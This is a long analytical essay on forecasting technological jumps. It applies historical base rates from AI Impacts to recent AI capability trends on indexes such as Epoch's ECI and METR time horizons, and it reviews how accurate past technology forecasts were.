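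The size of the missile jump was even easier to predict. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to be going very fast to travel far. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the horizontal speed it needs for a range $R$, when fired at 45 degrees, is

$$v = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For 1,600 miles this comes to about 6,900 knots, while the Lockheed Constellation airliner had crossed at 288 knots in 1945. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* calculates that any missile faster than 2,314 knots would have been a jump of more than 100 years. A slower one would have landed in the sea after less than 300 kilometres.

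So the first missile able to cross the Atlantic was bound to cause a large jump, unless aeroplanes became many times faster first. Grace thinks that someone watching the trends could plausibly have predicted the jump. The evidence was available by the end of the Second World War, since Germany's V-2 rocket had reached an altitude of 85 kilometres in 1942 and 175 in 1944. A forecaster would still have needed to estimate how quickly the range of rockets would grow and how much governments would spend extending it.

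The telegraph was in use on land before anyone laid a cable across the Atlantic. Companies led by the American businessman Cyrus Field made five attempts between 1857 and 1866, so anyone who followed the news knew that a jump was possible. But a forecaster who warned of a jump before every attempt would have had two hits and three false alarms. A lack of money caused most of the eight-year gap between the two working cables. The 1865 attempt also failed when the cable snapped after the ship had laid more than 1,000 miles of it, and Field had to form a new company to try again.

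The first cable was also a jump only for short messages. It took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a letter of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship.

Performance curves could help with jumps like these, but only if the forecaster plots the ability that the new technology still lacks. Disruption theory is also useful, because an aeroplane that can't reach Europe is the kind of inferior product that Christensen told managers to watch. His advice on where to look for such products would have been less helpful, since early aeroplanes were not a cheap, simple alternative for people who couldn't afford to travel by liner.

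### When the physics changes

Nuclear weapons depended on a physical process that nobody had used before. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace compares the energy stored in a kilogram of various materials. Hydrogen has the most of any chemical fuel listed, at 142 megajoules. The next material up is tritium, the lowest of the nuclear materials, at about 580,000.

An energy gap like this doesn't guarantee a jump, because the first version of a new technology often achieves only a small part of its potential. Jet engines can propel a car much faster than piston engines, yet the first jet-powered cars to break the land speed record were only slightly faster than their rivals. The record then started rising by 164 miles per hour a year instead of 1.8. Grace suggests that nuclear weapons were different because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, so engineers couldn't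 have started with a weak version.

A commenter disagreed, pointing out that weak nuclear weapons are possible and that the United States later built one equivalent to only 10 tons of TNT. Another commenter replied that even this bomb was extremely powerful for its weight, and that it mattered more whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to build in 1945, which neither of them knew.

Very few people could have given an early warning. Most physicists did not think nuclear weapons were plausible until about 1939, six years before the first bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* adds that nobody had considered investing in them earlier and decided against it. A forecaster with perfect data on the history of chemical explosives would have predicted another century of tiny improvements. A technology radar could have included fission in 1939 if physicists had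 helped to compile it, but a panel of working practitioners like Thoughtworks' would have missed it.

Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity with no resistance, show how theory can mislead a forecaster. They work only when very cold, and by the mid-1980s the record temperature had risen slowly but was still below 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* notes that physicists thought the leading theory, which had won its creators a Nobel Prize, ruled out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin. A forecaster would be tempted to use such a limit as the ceiling of an S-curve. In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that worked at 35 kelvin, and a year later another, YBCO, worked at 93.

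The 1986 discovery gave about a year's warning to anyone who realised that the supposed limit was wrong. It was 26 years ahead of the trend, but AI Impacts didn't consider it robust because the earlier record was uneven. A careful forecaster might have ignored it for the same reason.

Warning of a jump after every major discovery in physics would not work well either. Grace went through a list of advances in basic science and counted about 70 of similar importance in the 20th century. Only two of them led to jumps in the table above, so about 3% of the warnings would have been right. The true rate could be higher, since AI Impacts measured trends for only a few of the 70. But penicillin was on the list and produced no jump in the trends the researchers checked.

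### When someone decides to build something enormous

The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and on many measures nobody built a larger one for forty years. Grace found little explanation for the jump except that the ship's designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it was a good idea. The ship never filled its cargo holds and lost money for years before its owners sold it to lay cables, including the second transatlantic telegraph cable. The AI Impacts page on ship sizes attributes the jump to a mixture of technical innovation and "poor financial decisions".

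The size of the jump in years depends on the measure as well as the trend. Nuño Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* uses length and finds a jump of only about 40 years. The ship was not quite twice as long as its predecessors.

Germany built the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away, which required firing shells 42 kilometres high. The gun was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive and its barrel needed frequent replacement, but Germany mainly wanted it to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The George Washington Bridge, which became the world's busiest road bridge, may have been unusually long because so many people wanted to cross there. It also relied on a new theory of bridge design, which allowed its deck to be far thinner for its length than usual.

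Past performance is a poor guide to projects like these because it may have been well below what engineers could already achieve. Budgets, orders and building sites are better evidence. A bridge or a giant ship takes years to build in full view, so an observer can see the jump coming once work starts. None of the common business tools gives much warning before someone decides to build, although a scenario team could ask what a rival might do with an unlimited budget. Secrecy removes most of the remaining warning, as it did with the Paris Gun and the Manhattan Project (which cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices).

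Readers discussing *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* considered whether AI would resemble big ships and buildings more than lasers or nuclear weapons, with the most worrying systems being mostly scaled-up versions of existing ones. One reader found this plausible but unlikely, because the worrying capabilities are much more valuable than a tall building, so developers would have more reason to build them as soon as they could. If AI does progress mostly by scaling up, forecasters should watch spending closely.

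Jumps may also be more common on measures that people aren't trying hard to improve. Between 1841 and 1909, shipping lines competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest passenger liner across the Atlantic. The record crossing speed improved more smoothly in those years than later, when airlines cared less about it, which AI Impacts treats as weak evidence for the idea. Nuclear weapons also fit. The group estimates that each additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 prices, compared with $10,400 for TNT itself, so they brought no jump in explosive power per dollar, which would matter to a military trying to limit costs.

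### What should a forecaster expect after a jump?

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those, at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace concludes that a jump makes further fast progress much more likely, but warns that this quick observation needs checking.

Sparse data can produce the same pattern without any real jump. AI Impacts had figures for book production only every 50 or 100 years. If the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43 just after one figure, and the next figure came a century later, that next figure would be about 142 years ahead of the old trend even though production never jumped.

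A forecaster who has just seen a jump also needs to know how often jumps are followed by faster growth. The figure of 14 out of 15 instead measures how often a change in growth rate coincided with a jump. Twenty trends had at least one jump of ten years or more, and in 14 of them a jump coincided with a change in the growth rate. The share of individual jumps that coincided with such a change could be much lower, because those 20 trends contained 88 jumps in total.

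Large, robust jumps seldom came in groups. Of the 12 trends that had one, only two had another.

Nuclear weapons kept improving quickly. The best was about 4,500 times as effective as TNT in 1945 and 5 million times as effective by 1960. The Egyptians built five record-breaking pyramids in about a century, the tallest 146.5 metres high, but nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

Superconductors had a much shorter burst of fast progress. After YBCO, the record temperature rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, compared with 0.41 before. The burst ended in 1993 at 133 kelvin, which remained the record at ordinary pressure for 33 years. *Research Team Breaks 33-Year Ambient Pressure Superconductivity Record* (James, 2026) describes how physicists at the University of Houston reached 151 kelvin by squeezing a material and releasing the pressure very quickly. If progress had continued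 at 5.7 kelvin a year, the record would now be about 320 kelvin (47°C). The actual gain since 1993 has averaged 0.55 kelvin a year, only slightly faster than before the jump.

After a jump, it would make sense to keep two forecasts that start from the new level, one with the old growth rate and one with a faster rate. AI Impacts' rule of waiting for a second fast data point before changing the trend is a reasonable way to choose between them, if the next data point arrives soon enough to be useful.

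### Chess and image recognition

Two of the 38 trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of even ten years. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from a Swedish association that plays chess programs against each other. The best program's rating rose in nearly a straight line from 1984 to 2018. The widely publicized 1997 win by IBM's Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov, didn't affect this trend, because the association tests programs on standard computers and Deep Blue was a purpose-built machine.

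The one noticeable jump, in 2008, was four years ahead of trend. It came when a strong new chess program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead just as the association began using faster computers. The jump was smaller on other rating lists, where the computers hadn't changed. A forecaster who sees a surprising result should therefore check whether the testing conditions have changed.

The other trend was the error rate in the contest that AlexNet won in 2012. In the previous two years, every team had mislabelled at least 25% of the images, whereas AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. According to AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition*, this was three years ahead of the trend in the error rate itself, four years ahead of the trend in its logarithm and six years ahead of the trend in its reciprocal. Two earlier contests were too few to show which of these trends was the right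 one to use.

AlexNet still surprised most researchers. It learned from ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled images that Fei-Fei Li's team had released in 2009. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* recounts that many of Li's colleagues had doubted that so many images would help, and that ImageNet received little attention at first. An important precursor was therefore public for three years, but a forecaster would have had to disagree with most experts to see its value.

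This fits a pattern that Korzekwa (2022) describes in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, a later AI Impacts article. Many famous advances follow lesser-known ones, and the first version of a new technology usually has little practical use but improves very quickly. Korzekwa had not rigorously checked how widely this holds. If the pattern is real, forecasters should spend more time on obscure early versions than on famous products, though most of those early versions will presumably come to nothing.

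### How far can we trust the base rates?

The most serious problem is that the trends chosen were ones that seemed likely to contain jumps, so Grace treats the 32% as, at best, an upper limit on how common large, robust jumps are in trends generally.

The mix of measures makes the problem worse. Sixteen of the 38 trends were what AI Impacts calls product features, which are desirable but not the main purpose of the product, such as the size of ships. These averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. Selection may also explain some of that difference, since people easily notice an unusually large ship and suggest it.

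The data are also unreliable, especially before 1800. Two 18th-century cotton gins seem to be more than a thousand years ahead of trend, but the researchers may have missed earlier machines. Grace expects many small errors, but would be surprised if corrections added or removed more than three of the large, robust events.

Measuring jumps in years creates a bias in the other direction. The faster a technology is already improving, the harder it is to jump ahead by a century's worth of progress at the earlier rate, so the study may understate how abrupt recent progress has been. Seven of the nine robust jumps since 1900, counting both large and moderate ones, had happened by 1960.

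To avoid choosing trends that looked promising, Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology and read briefly about each. Nineteen seemed to have had a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. Sempere considered 12 of the jumps big, which is 24% of the sample, and guessed that a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. About 8% of technologies would then have had a large, robust jump, a quarter of AI Impacts' figure.

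A researcher from AI Impacts replied that the group had already studied eight technologies on the list. Sempere thought nearly all of these had probably had a big jump. The group had found large, robust jumps in three of the eight, which is close to Sempere's guess of a third. The researcher also suspected that broad categories such as robotics would have more jumps than narrow ones because they include more technologies. When Sempere checked, broad and narrow categories had big jumps equally often, but the check covered only 50 cases, all judged by one person.

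Sempere also found that technologies with a big jump after 1750 took an average of 88 years to have one, counting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. This suggests a yearly chance of about 1%, but only for technologies that jump at some point. After allowing for those that never do, Sempere estimated about 0.1% a year, the same as AI Impacts' estimate.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because Sempere's 1% comes from big jumps in general and the waiting times leave out technologies that have not yet jumped. If the 50 technologies had each existed for an average of 200 years since 1750, four large, robust jumps among them would give a rate of about 0.04% a year.

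For AI, Sempere raised the estimated chance of a large, robust jump to about 30%, and the yearly chance, assuming there will be one, to 2%. Multiplying these gives about 0.6% a year. Sempere admitted that the adjustment wasn't principled and cautioned that such rates might apply only while humans are doing the research.

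## Has AI capability jumped, and by how much?

Neither of the AI trends that AI Impacts studied covers large language models. The most careful test for those is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). Epoch fitted eight curves to each of four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later scores.

### Four measures and eight curves

The four measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a custom index built from several maths benchmarks, and a measure from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, a model has five attempts to write working code and can't use outside tools.

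The slowest-growing of the eight curves was a straight line, and the fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. Most of the others bent smoothly upwards. One candidate was a pair of separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The lines don't have to meet, so they can represent both a jump and a change in growth rate. The jump is the gap between the lines when reasoning models first appear, and the change in growth rate is the ratio of their slopes.

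A more flexible curve can always fit past data more closely, so Epoch compared the curves with a hindcast. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and recorded its errors over the next six months, a horizon they had chosen beforehand. They repeated this, adding one model at a time, until the data ran out. They also checked whether dropping a single model would change which curve won, and whether counting only record-breaking models, rather than all the main releases, made a difference.

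Progress had sped up on the ECI, the time horizon and the maths index. Across those three measures, the pair of lines predicted best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models followed by a trend two to three times as steep. But several of the smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch couldn't determine the growth rate. This seriously limits forecasting, because a hyperbola and a straight line can give similar values for 2025 but very different ones for 2028.

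The hindcast also gave the pair of lines some advantage, because Epoch's researchers knew in 2026 that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in June 2024, three months before OpenAI released the first ones, would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them. The test therefore supports the pair of lines as a description of what happened, but it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the break.

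On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best. Epoch suggests this is because laboratories haven't trained their models for such restricted conditions. But Epoch also had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, which may be too little to detect a change. The other three measures concentrate on maths and programming, where laboratories can use reinforcement learning most easily because a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

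In an earlier analysis of when the change happened, Epoch AI estimated that growth in the ECI sped up by 90% in April 2024, and growth in METR's time horizon by 40% in October 2024. April is five months too early for reasoning models to be the cause, but the date could easily be off by several months because only a handful of models set records each year. Laboratories were also changing other things, including how much reinforcement learning they used.

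### The jump when reasoning models arrived

The size of the 2024 jump can be calculated from Epoch's September 2026 figures, which are also the source of the rates of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. The gap of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate.

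Epoch AI also gives a 90% prediction interval for each line, the range where the next record-breaking model should score nine times out of ten if the trend holds. o1-mini scored 136.6, and the old trend's interval went up to 137.7, so someone who saw only that score could reasonably have kept the old trend. The full version of o1, released in December, scored 142.7. By then the old trend's interval went up to 139.2 and the line itself was at 134.3, which put o1 about 16 months ahead of the line.

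The first clear sign of a break came three months after the first reasoning model. A forecaster working at the time would probably have seen it later, because Epoch calculated the intervals with data that nobody had in 2024.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company didn't release it to the public. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. On that version, its models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year along a nearly straight line. The last of them, Claude Opus 4.6, came out on 5 February with a score of about 153, and Mythos Preview scored about 161. (Both scores are readings from a chart.)

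A gain of 8 points is about six months of progress at the old rate, and it took two months. By AI Impacts' formula, the size of the jump was

$$\frac{8}{15.5} - 0.17 \approx 0.35 \text{ years}$$

or about four months ahead of trend. Anthropic also calculated how much its trend had steepened, and the answer depended heavily on where the new trend was supposed to start. Starting it at Opus 4.5 gave 28.8 points a year, and starting it one model later, at Opus 4.6, gave 67.4. The steeper rate implies a gain of 11 points in two months instead of 8, which would put Mythos Preview six or seven months ahead.

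AI Impacts' threshold for a historical jump, ten years of progress at once, is some 20 to 30 times higher than this. On the ECI, that would be a single gain of more than 140 points. The entire rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to the best models of November 2026 was about 48 points.

#### Was it a break in the trend?

When Benjamin Todd wrote *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch had not scored Mythos Preview. Todd cites an outside estimate for the model of about 161 on Epoch's scale, which is only about one month ahead of the trend line, then at 159.5. Todd had also heard that 161 was probably a little too high, because Anthropic had anchored its index to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

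However, as a commenter pointed out to Todd, this estimate is a conversion of Anthropic's own scores, so it isn't independent evidence. The same data can show a jump on Anthropic's chart and very little on Epoch's because Anthropic's trend line follows its own models, while Epoch's follows the best model from any company. In February, Opus 4.6 was 2.2 points below Epoch's line, or nearly two months behind. If the estimate of 161 is right, Anthropic went from slightly behind the industry's trend to slightly ahead of it, which would be a large step for the company but a small advance for AI as a whole.

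The contents of the indexes may matter too. Todd guesses that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks, while maths has more influence at the top end of Epoch's. Someone worried about AI speeding up AI research might reasonably pay more attention to Anthropic's.

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored in line with the company's earlier trend. This is weaker evidence against a jump than it looks, because Mythos Preview appears to have been a much larger model, and a smaller model's lower score doesn't undo its record. But it does count against the idea that all of Anthropic's later models would improve at the faster rate.

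METR's time horizon couldn't show whether capability had jumped. Todd used the correlation between Anthropic's index and METR's results to predict a horizon of around 40 hours for Mythos Preview, but METR's longest task was 30 hours. Anthropic's steepest rate, with horizons doubling every three months, gives a prediction of nearly 90 hours. METR's confidence interval for the previous model, Opus 4.6, which was two months older, reached 66 hours, so a result of 40 hours would have been within that model's margin of error. Todd thought the horizon at an 80% success rate would be more informative, because the predicted value was about six hours, well within the range of METR's tasks.

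#### What could have caused it?

Todd thinks the most likely explanations are an unusually large training run and chance, which includes Anthropic catching up. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company that uses several years' worth of growth in computing power at once gets its next model early, but it can't keep doing so, and progress should then slow.

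More worryingly, AI may have begun to speed up Anthropic's research. In an informal poll, the company's technical staff put the productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Todd is sceptical, partly because METR found programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. He cites Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6-fold. Research also needs computing power, so Todd reckons this would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast.

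Two months of work would produce about 3 points at 1.2 times the old rate and 5 points at double the old rate, neither of which is close to 8. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion by interviewing the people involved, and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It said the details were too sensitive to publish, but it gave outside reviewers more information.

Scores from the months after Mythos Preview don't suggest a faster trend either. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on Epoch's index on 23 April, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, half a point above the trend line. Epoch lists no higher score from then until mid-August, by which time the record was 2 points below the line.

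### Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

The plateau ended in the autumn. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and on 9 November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one underlying model. Fable is the public version, with stronger safeguards against misuse. In its 11 November newsletter, Epoch gave Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. About a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it.

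Epoch's trend line, extended from the summer, reaches 167.9 on 9 November, with a 90% interval of about 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was about 6 points above the line, or five months ahead of trend. That is right at the upper edge of what Epoch would expect if the trend had not changed. GPT-6.2 Astra was in almost the same position.

However, Epoch estimates all models and benchmarks together, so new results can change the scores of old models. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, and Epoch's newsletter gave it 169 two months later. If other recent models went up by a similar amount, the trend line should go up too, and Fable 5.2 would be less than three months ahead.

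Comparing Fable 5.2 with the previous record from the same newsletter, GPT-6 Astra, avoids most of this problem. Fable 5.2 scored 5 points higher 67 days later. The usual rate would have added 2.6 points in that time, so Fable 5.2 is about two months ahead of the old trend continued from GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Date | Scale | Ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Epoch, trend for non-reasoning models | 16 months |
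| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Anthropic's version | 4 to 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Epoch, outside estimate | 1 month |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Epoch | 2 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Epoch | under 1 month, or 3 after revision |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | Epoch | 5 months, or under 3 if the trend also moved |

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are good evidence that the best models have reached a higher level, since two companies got there separately. They look like the two fast data points that AI Impacts would want before starting a new trend, but they came out about a week apart, so they are almost no evidence of how fast the level will rise from here. A manager would also expect a step up after a flat summer, since Sood and Tellis found the same pattern of plateaus and jumps in ordinary technologies.

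Other indexes show the gains at different releases. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra at 61, the same as OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 5 points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1. On Epoch's index, GPT-6 Astra had beaten both. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported a 5-point gain for GPT-6.2 Astra. That index alone would therefore suggest that OpenAI made no progress in September and jumped in November. Artificial Analysis had apparently also changed its scoring in between, because GPT-6 Astra's score had dropped to about 57.

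A model can be ahead or behind depending on the subject. Lee calculated separate versions of the ECI for maths, where GPT-6 Astra scored 170, and for software engineering, where it scored 164 and trailed Fable 5.1. The 6-point gap between Astra's two scores equals about five months of progress, as much as Fable 5.2's lead over the trend.

Gains on the index may also overstate improvement at office work. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

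### Smooth indexes and sudden leaps

Scores on single benchmarks can move far more abruptly. FrontierMath is Epoch's set of very hard maths problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports as 98%. Epoch had revised the test since the launch (OpenAI labels it "v2"), so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the revision is unlikely to account for most of the 93-point gain.

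This looks like a leap, but steady progress on the ECI could produce it, because Epoch models each benchmark score as a logistic function of capability. The best models scored about 148 on the index in July 2025 and 166 in September 2026. If we choose the steepness so that a Tier 4 score goes from 5% to 97.6% over that range, the points in between are:

| ECI score | Expected Tier 4 score |
|---|---|
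| 148 | 6% |
| 152 | 21% |
| 156 | 53% |
| 160 | 82% |
| 164 | 95% |

Each row comes about three and a half months after the one above. A model's expected score rises from 21% to 82% in seven months, without any jump in the underlying index. These figures are only illustrative, because a model's ability in maths can differ from its overall score. Epoch AI plots real curves for each benchmark and notes that the steep ones should saturate quickly. Scores on a steep benchmark barely move for a long time, then rise very fast, and soon afterwards the benchmark is useless to forecasters.

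OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. Hacking was the ability that alarmed people most about Mythos Preview. It is a good candidate for a jump that matters outside tests, because an attacker often has to get many steps right in a row. If each of ten steps works 80% of the time, the whole attack works 11% of the time. If each step works 95% of the time, the attack works 60% of the time.

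The number of software vulnerabilities that people disclose after a model like Mythos Preview appears is poor evidence of how abruptly the model improved. The count also depends on how many people are searching, how much code they search and who has access to the model. Anthropic still limits Mythos to organisations that pass its checks. People who find a flaw commonly wait for a fix before publishing it, so the count would lag behind the capability by weeks or months. A surge in disclosures would still be good evidence that defenders have a new problem.

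Some feats have no earlier trend to compare them with. During testing, Anthropic's new model wrote a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. There is no series of earlier times for the same job, so nobody can say how many years ahead of trend this result was.

A model can also cross an important threshold without being far ahead of trend. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI judged GPT-6.2 Astra to be its first public model at the "High" level for AI self-improvement. A safety team that waited for a large jump before acting could miss this kind of change.

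### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden gains on single tests. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues defined "emergent abilities" as those that are absent in smaller language models and present in larger ones. On one arithmetic test, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and then did much better. Nobody could have predicted this by extrapolating from the smaller versions. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, laboratories would have no warning.

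Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness came mostly from the marking. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each digit or word right with probability $p$, independently, then it gets an answer of length $n$ completely right with probability

$$p^n$$

For a ten-part answer, raising $p$, the chance of getting each part right, from 0.5 to 0.7 takes the score from 0.1% to 3%, which is easy to miss on a small test. Raising $p$ to 0.9 takes the score to 35%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests involved two scoring methods, neither of which gave partial credit. When they marked the same models' arithmetic by how close each answer was, the models improved smoothly.

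Later work supports parts of both positions. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by how well they predicted text rather than by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until prediction error fell below a certain point, even with smoother scoring, which suggests that some thresholds are real. In the same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on a task and found that the ability appeared at a smaller scale. They used this shift to predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power would have the ability.

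Schaeffer's argument is useful for forecasting, even though it doesn't make sudden changes harmless. A successful attack does a company the same damage even if last year's failed attacks were gradually getting closer to working. But a forecaster who had measured each step separately could have predicted the 60% success rate. The argument helps little with changes like the arrival of reasoning models, because Wei and Schaeffer both compared larger and smaller models built in much the same way.

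### Does a point on the index mean anything?

In August 2026 Gregory Lewis made a criticism that also applies to the smooth indexes. To measure the size of a jump, a forecaster needs a scale on which equal intervals represent equal differences in capability, as degrees on a thermometer do for temperature. Lewis argues that AI has no such scale, so a benchmark can show that one model is better than another but not how much better.

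METR's results for two Claude models show how much this matters. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 one of 719. On an ordinary scale, Opus 4.6 added more capability in 73 days than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis regards as absurd. We can also calculate how far ahead of trend Opus 4.6 was, using the rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 as the earlier trend:

| | Ordinary scale | Logarithmic scale |
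|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 (109 days) | 156 minutes | 1.1 doublings |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 (73 days) | 426 minutes | 1.3 doublings |
| Time needed at the earlier rate | 298 days | 129 days |
| Ahead of trend | over 7 months | under 2 months |

Both columns use the same models and dates. Most researchers prefer the logarithmic scale because the trend on it is straighter. A straight line is convenient to extrapolate, but it doesn't prove that the scale is right. Lewis suggests that time horizons grow exponentially partly because of how people work. The time a person needs for a task seems to multiply with each step up in difficulty, so even a model that improves steadily would pass tasks of rapidly increasing length.

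The ECI has the same problem. Epoch assumes that scores on every benchmark follow the same logistic shape, apart from differences in difficulty and steepness, and this assumption determines the distances between models. Other shapes might fit about as well. Lewis found that replacing each model's ECI score with its rank hardly changed the chart, although rank is clearly a bad measure of capability, since a company could make it rise faster by splitting one improvement into ten releases.

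Lewis also suggests that the acceleration in 2024 could reflect a change in the tests. Around the time that reasoning models appeared, researchers published many new benchmarks in maths, coding and multi-step reasoning. These separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as the older benchmarks, and they test what reasoning models are best at. METR's task set has a similar break between very short software tasks and longer ones. If the tests behind the ECI and the time horizon changed in the same way at the same time, both measures would bend upwards even without faster progress, so their agreement would be weak evidence of an acceleration. WeirdML, a single benchmark with no such break, showed no acceleration.

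This is a plausible worry, but Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. Epoch's model already allows for benchmarks that separate models more sharply, so sharper tests shouldn't by themselves make progress look faster if the model's other assumptions are roughly right. WeirdML also has the short history that Epoch mentioned. A better test would run models from 2023 to 2026 on one fixed and varied set of questions. That set would be hard to build, and it would need a wide enough range of difficulty that the early models don't all score near zero and the late ones near 100%.

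Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by measuring how long a lead lasts, which only requires knowing which of two models is better. If the outside estimate for Mythos Preview is right, GPT-5.5 Pro matched it 16 days after Anthropic's announcement, and stretching the scale wouldn't change that. But nobody knows how long a lead will last until a rival has caught up.

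## Did expert panels and forecasters foresee AI's jumps?

A new model can match the trend exactly and still surprise people who expected the trend to stop. To measure their surprise, we need forecasts that they wrote down beforehand, with dates. Researchers have checked hundreds of such forecasts about older technologies. The record for AI is much shorter, but many forecasts made since 2022 can now be checked.

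### How older technology forecasts turned out

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested whether nine features of about 300 forecasts affected their accuracy. Only the method and how far ahead the forecaster was looking made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually, so experts seem better at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when.

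*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that 38% or 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones. A forecast counted as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 about 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

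Carie Mullins, a member of the same team, extended the work in 2012 for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), trend methods again did better than opinion on timing. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, then looked only at forecasts of ten years or more, on subjects such as population and energy as well as technology. The team found 761 usable forecasts in 16 documents and managed to check 435 of them. These are the results for the five main methods, with the timing error averaged over the events that did happen:

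| Method | Forecasts checked | Successful | Average timing error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 48% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trend analysis | 37 | 41% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 109 | 38% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 30% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 16% | 10.1 years |

Quantitative trends beat expert opinion by three to one, but 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the research organisation RAND. Some of its questions were odd. For example, it predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Half of the successful trend forecasts also came from a single NASA document. Without it, the success rate for quantitative trends falls to about 37%, much the same as for models.

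Mullins's test could show only whether a method did worse than a random guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. Failing to show that a method was worse doesn't prove it was better, so the test doesn't support Mullins's conclusion that every method beat guessing. Mullins also found that forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded as often as ten-year ones, but they weren't necessarily as accurate, because the 30% rule gives a 30-year forecast a window of 18 years and a ten-year forecast only six.

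Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the review, found it difficult to learn much from this study or the earlier ones (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019). Old forecasts rarely came with probabilities. They also usually had no simple baseline forecast to compare them with, so nobody can tell whether a forecaster was skilful or had picked easy questions.

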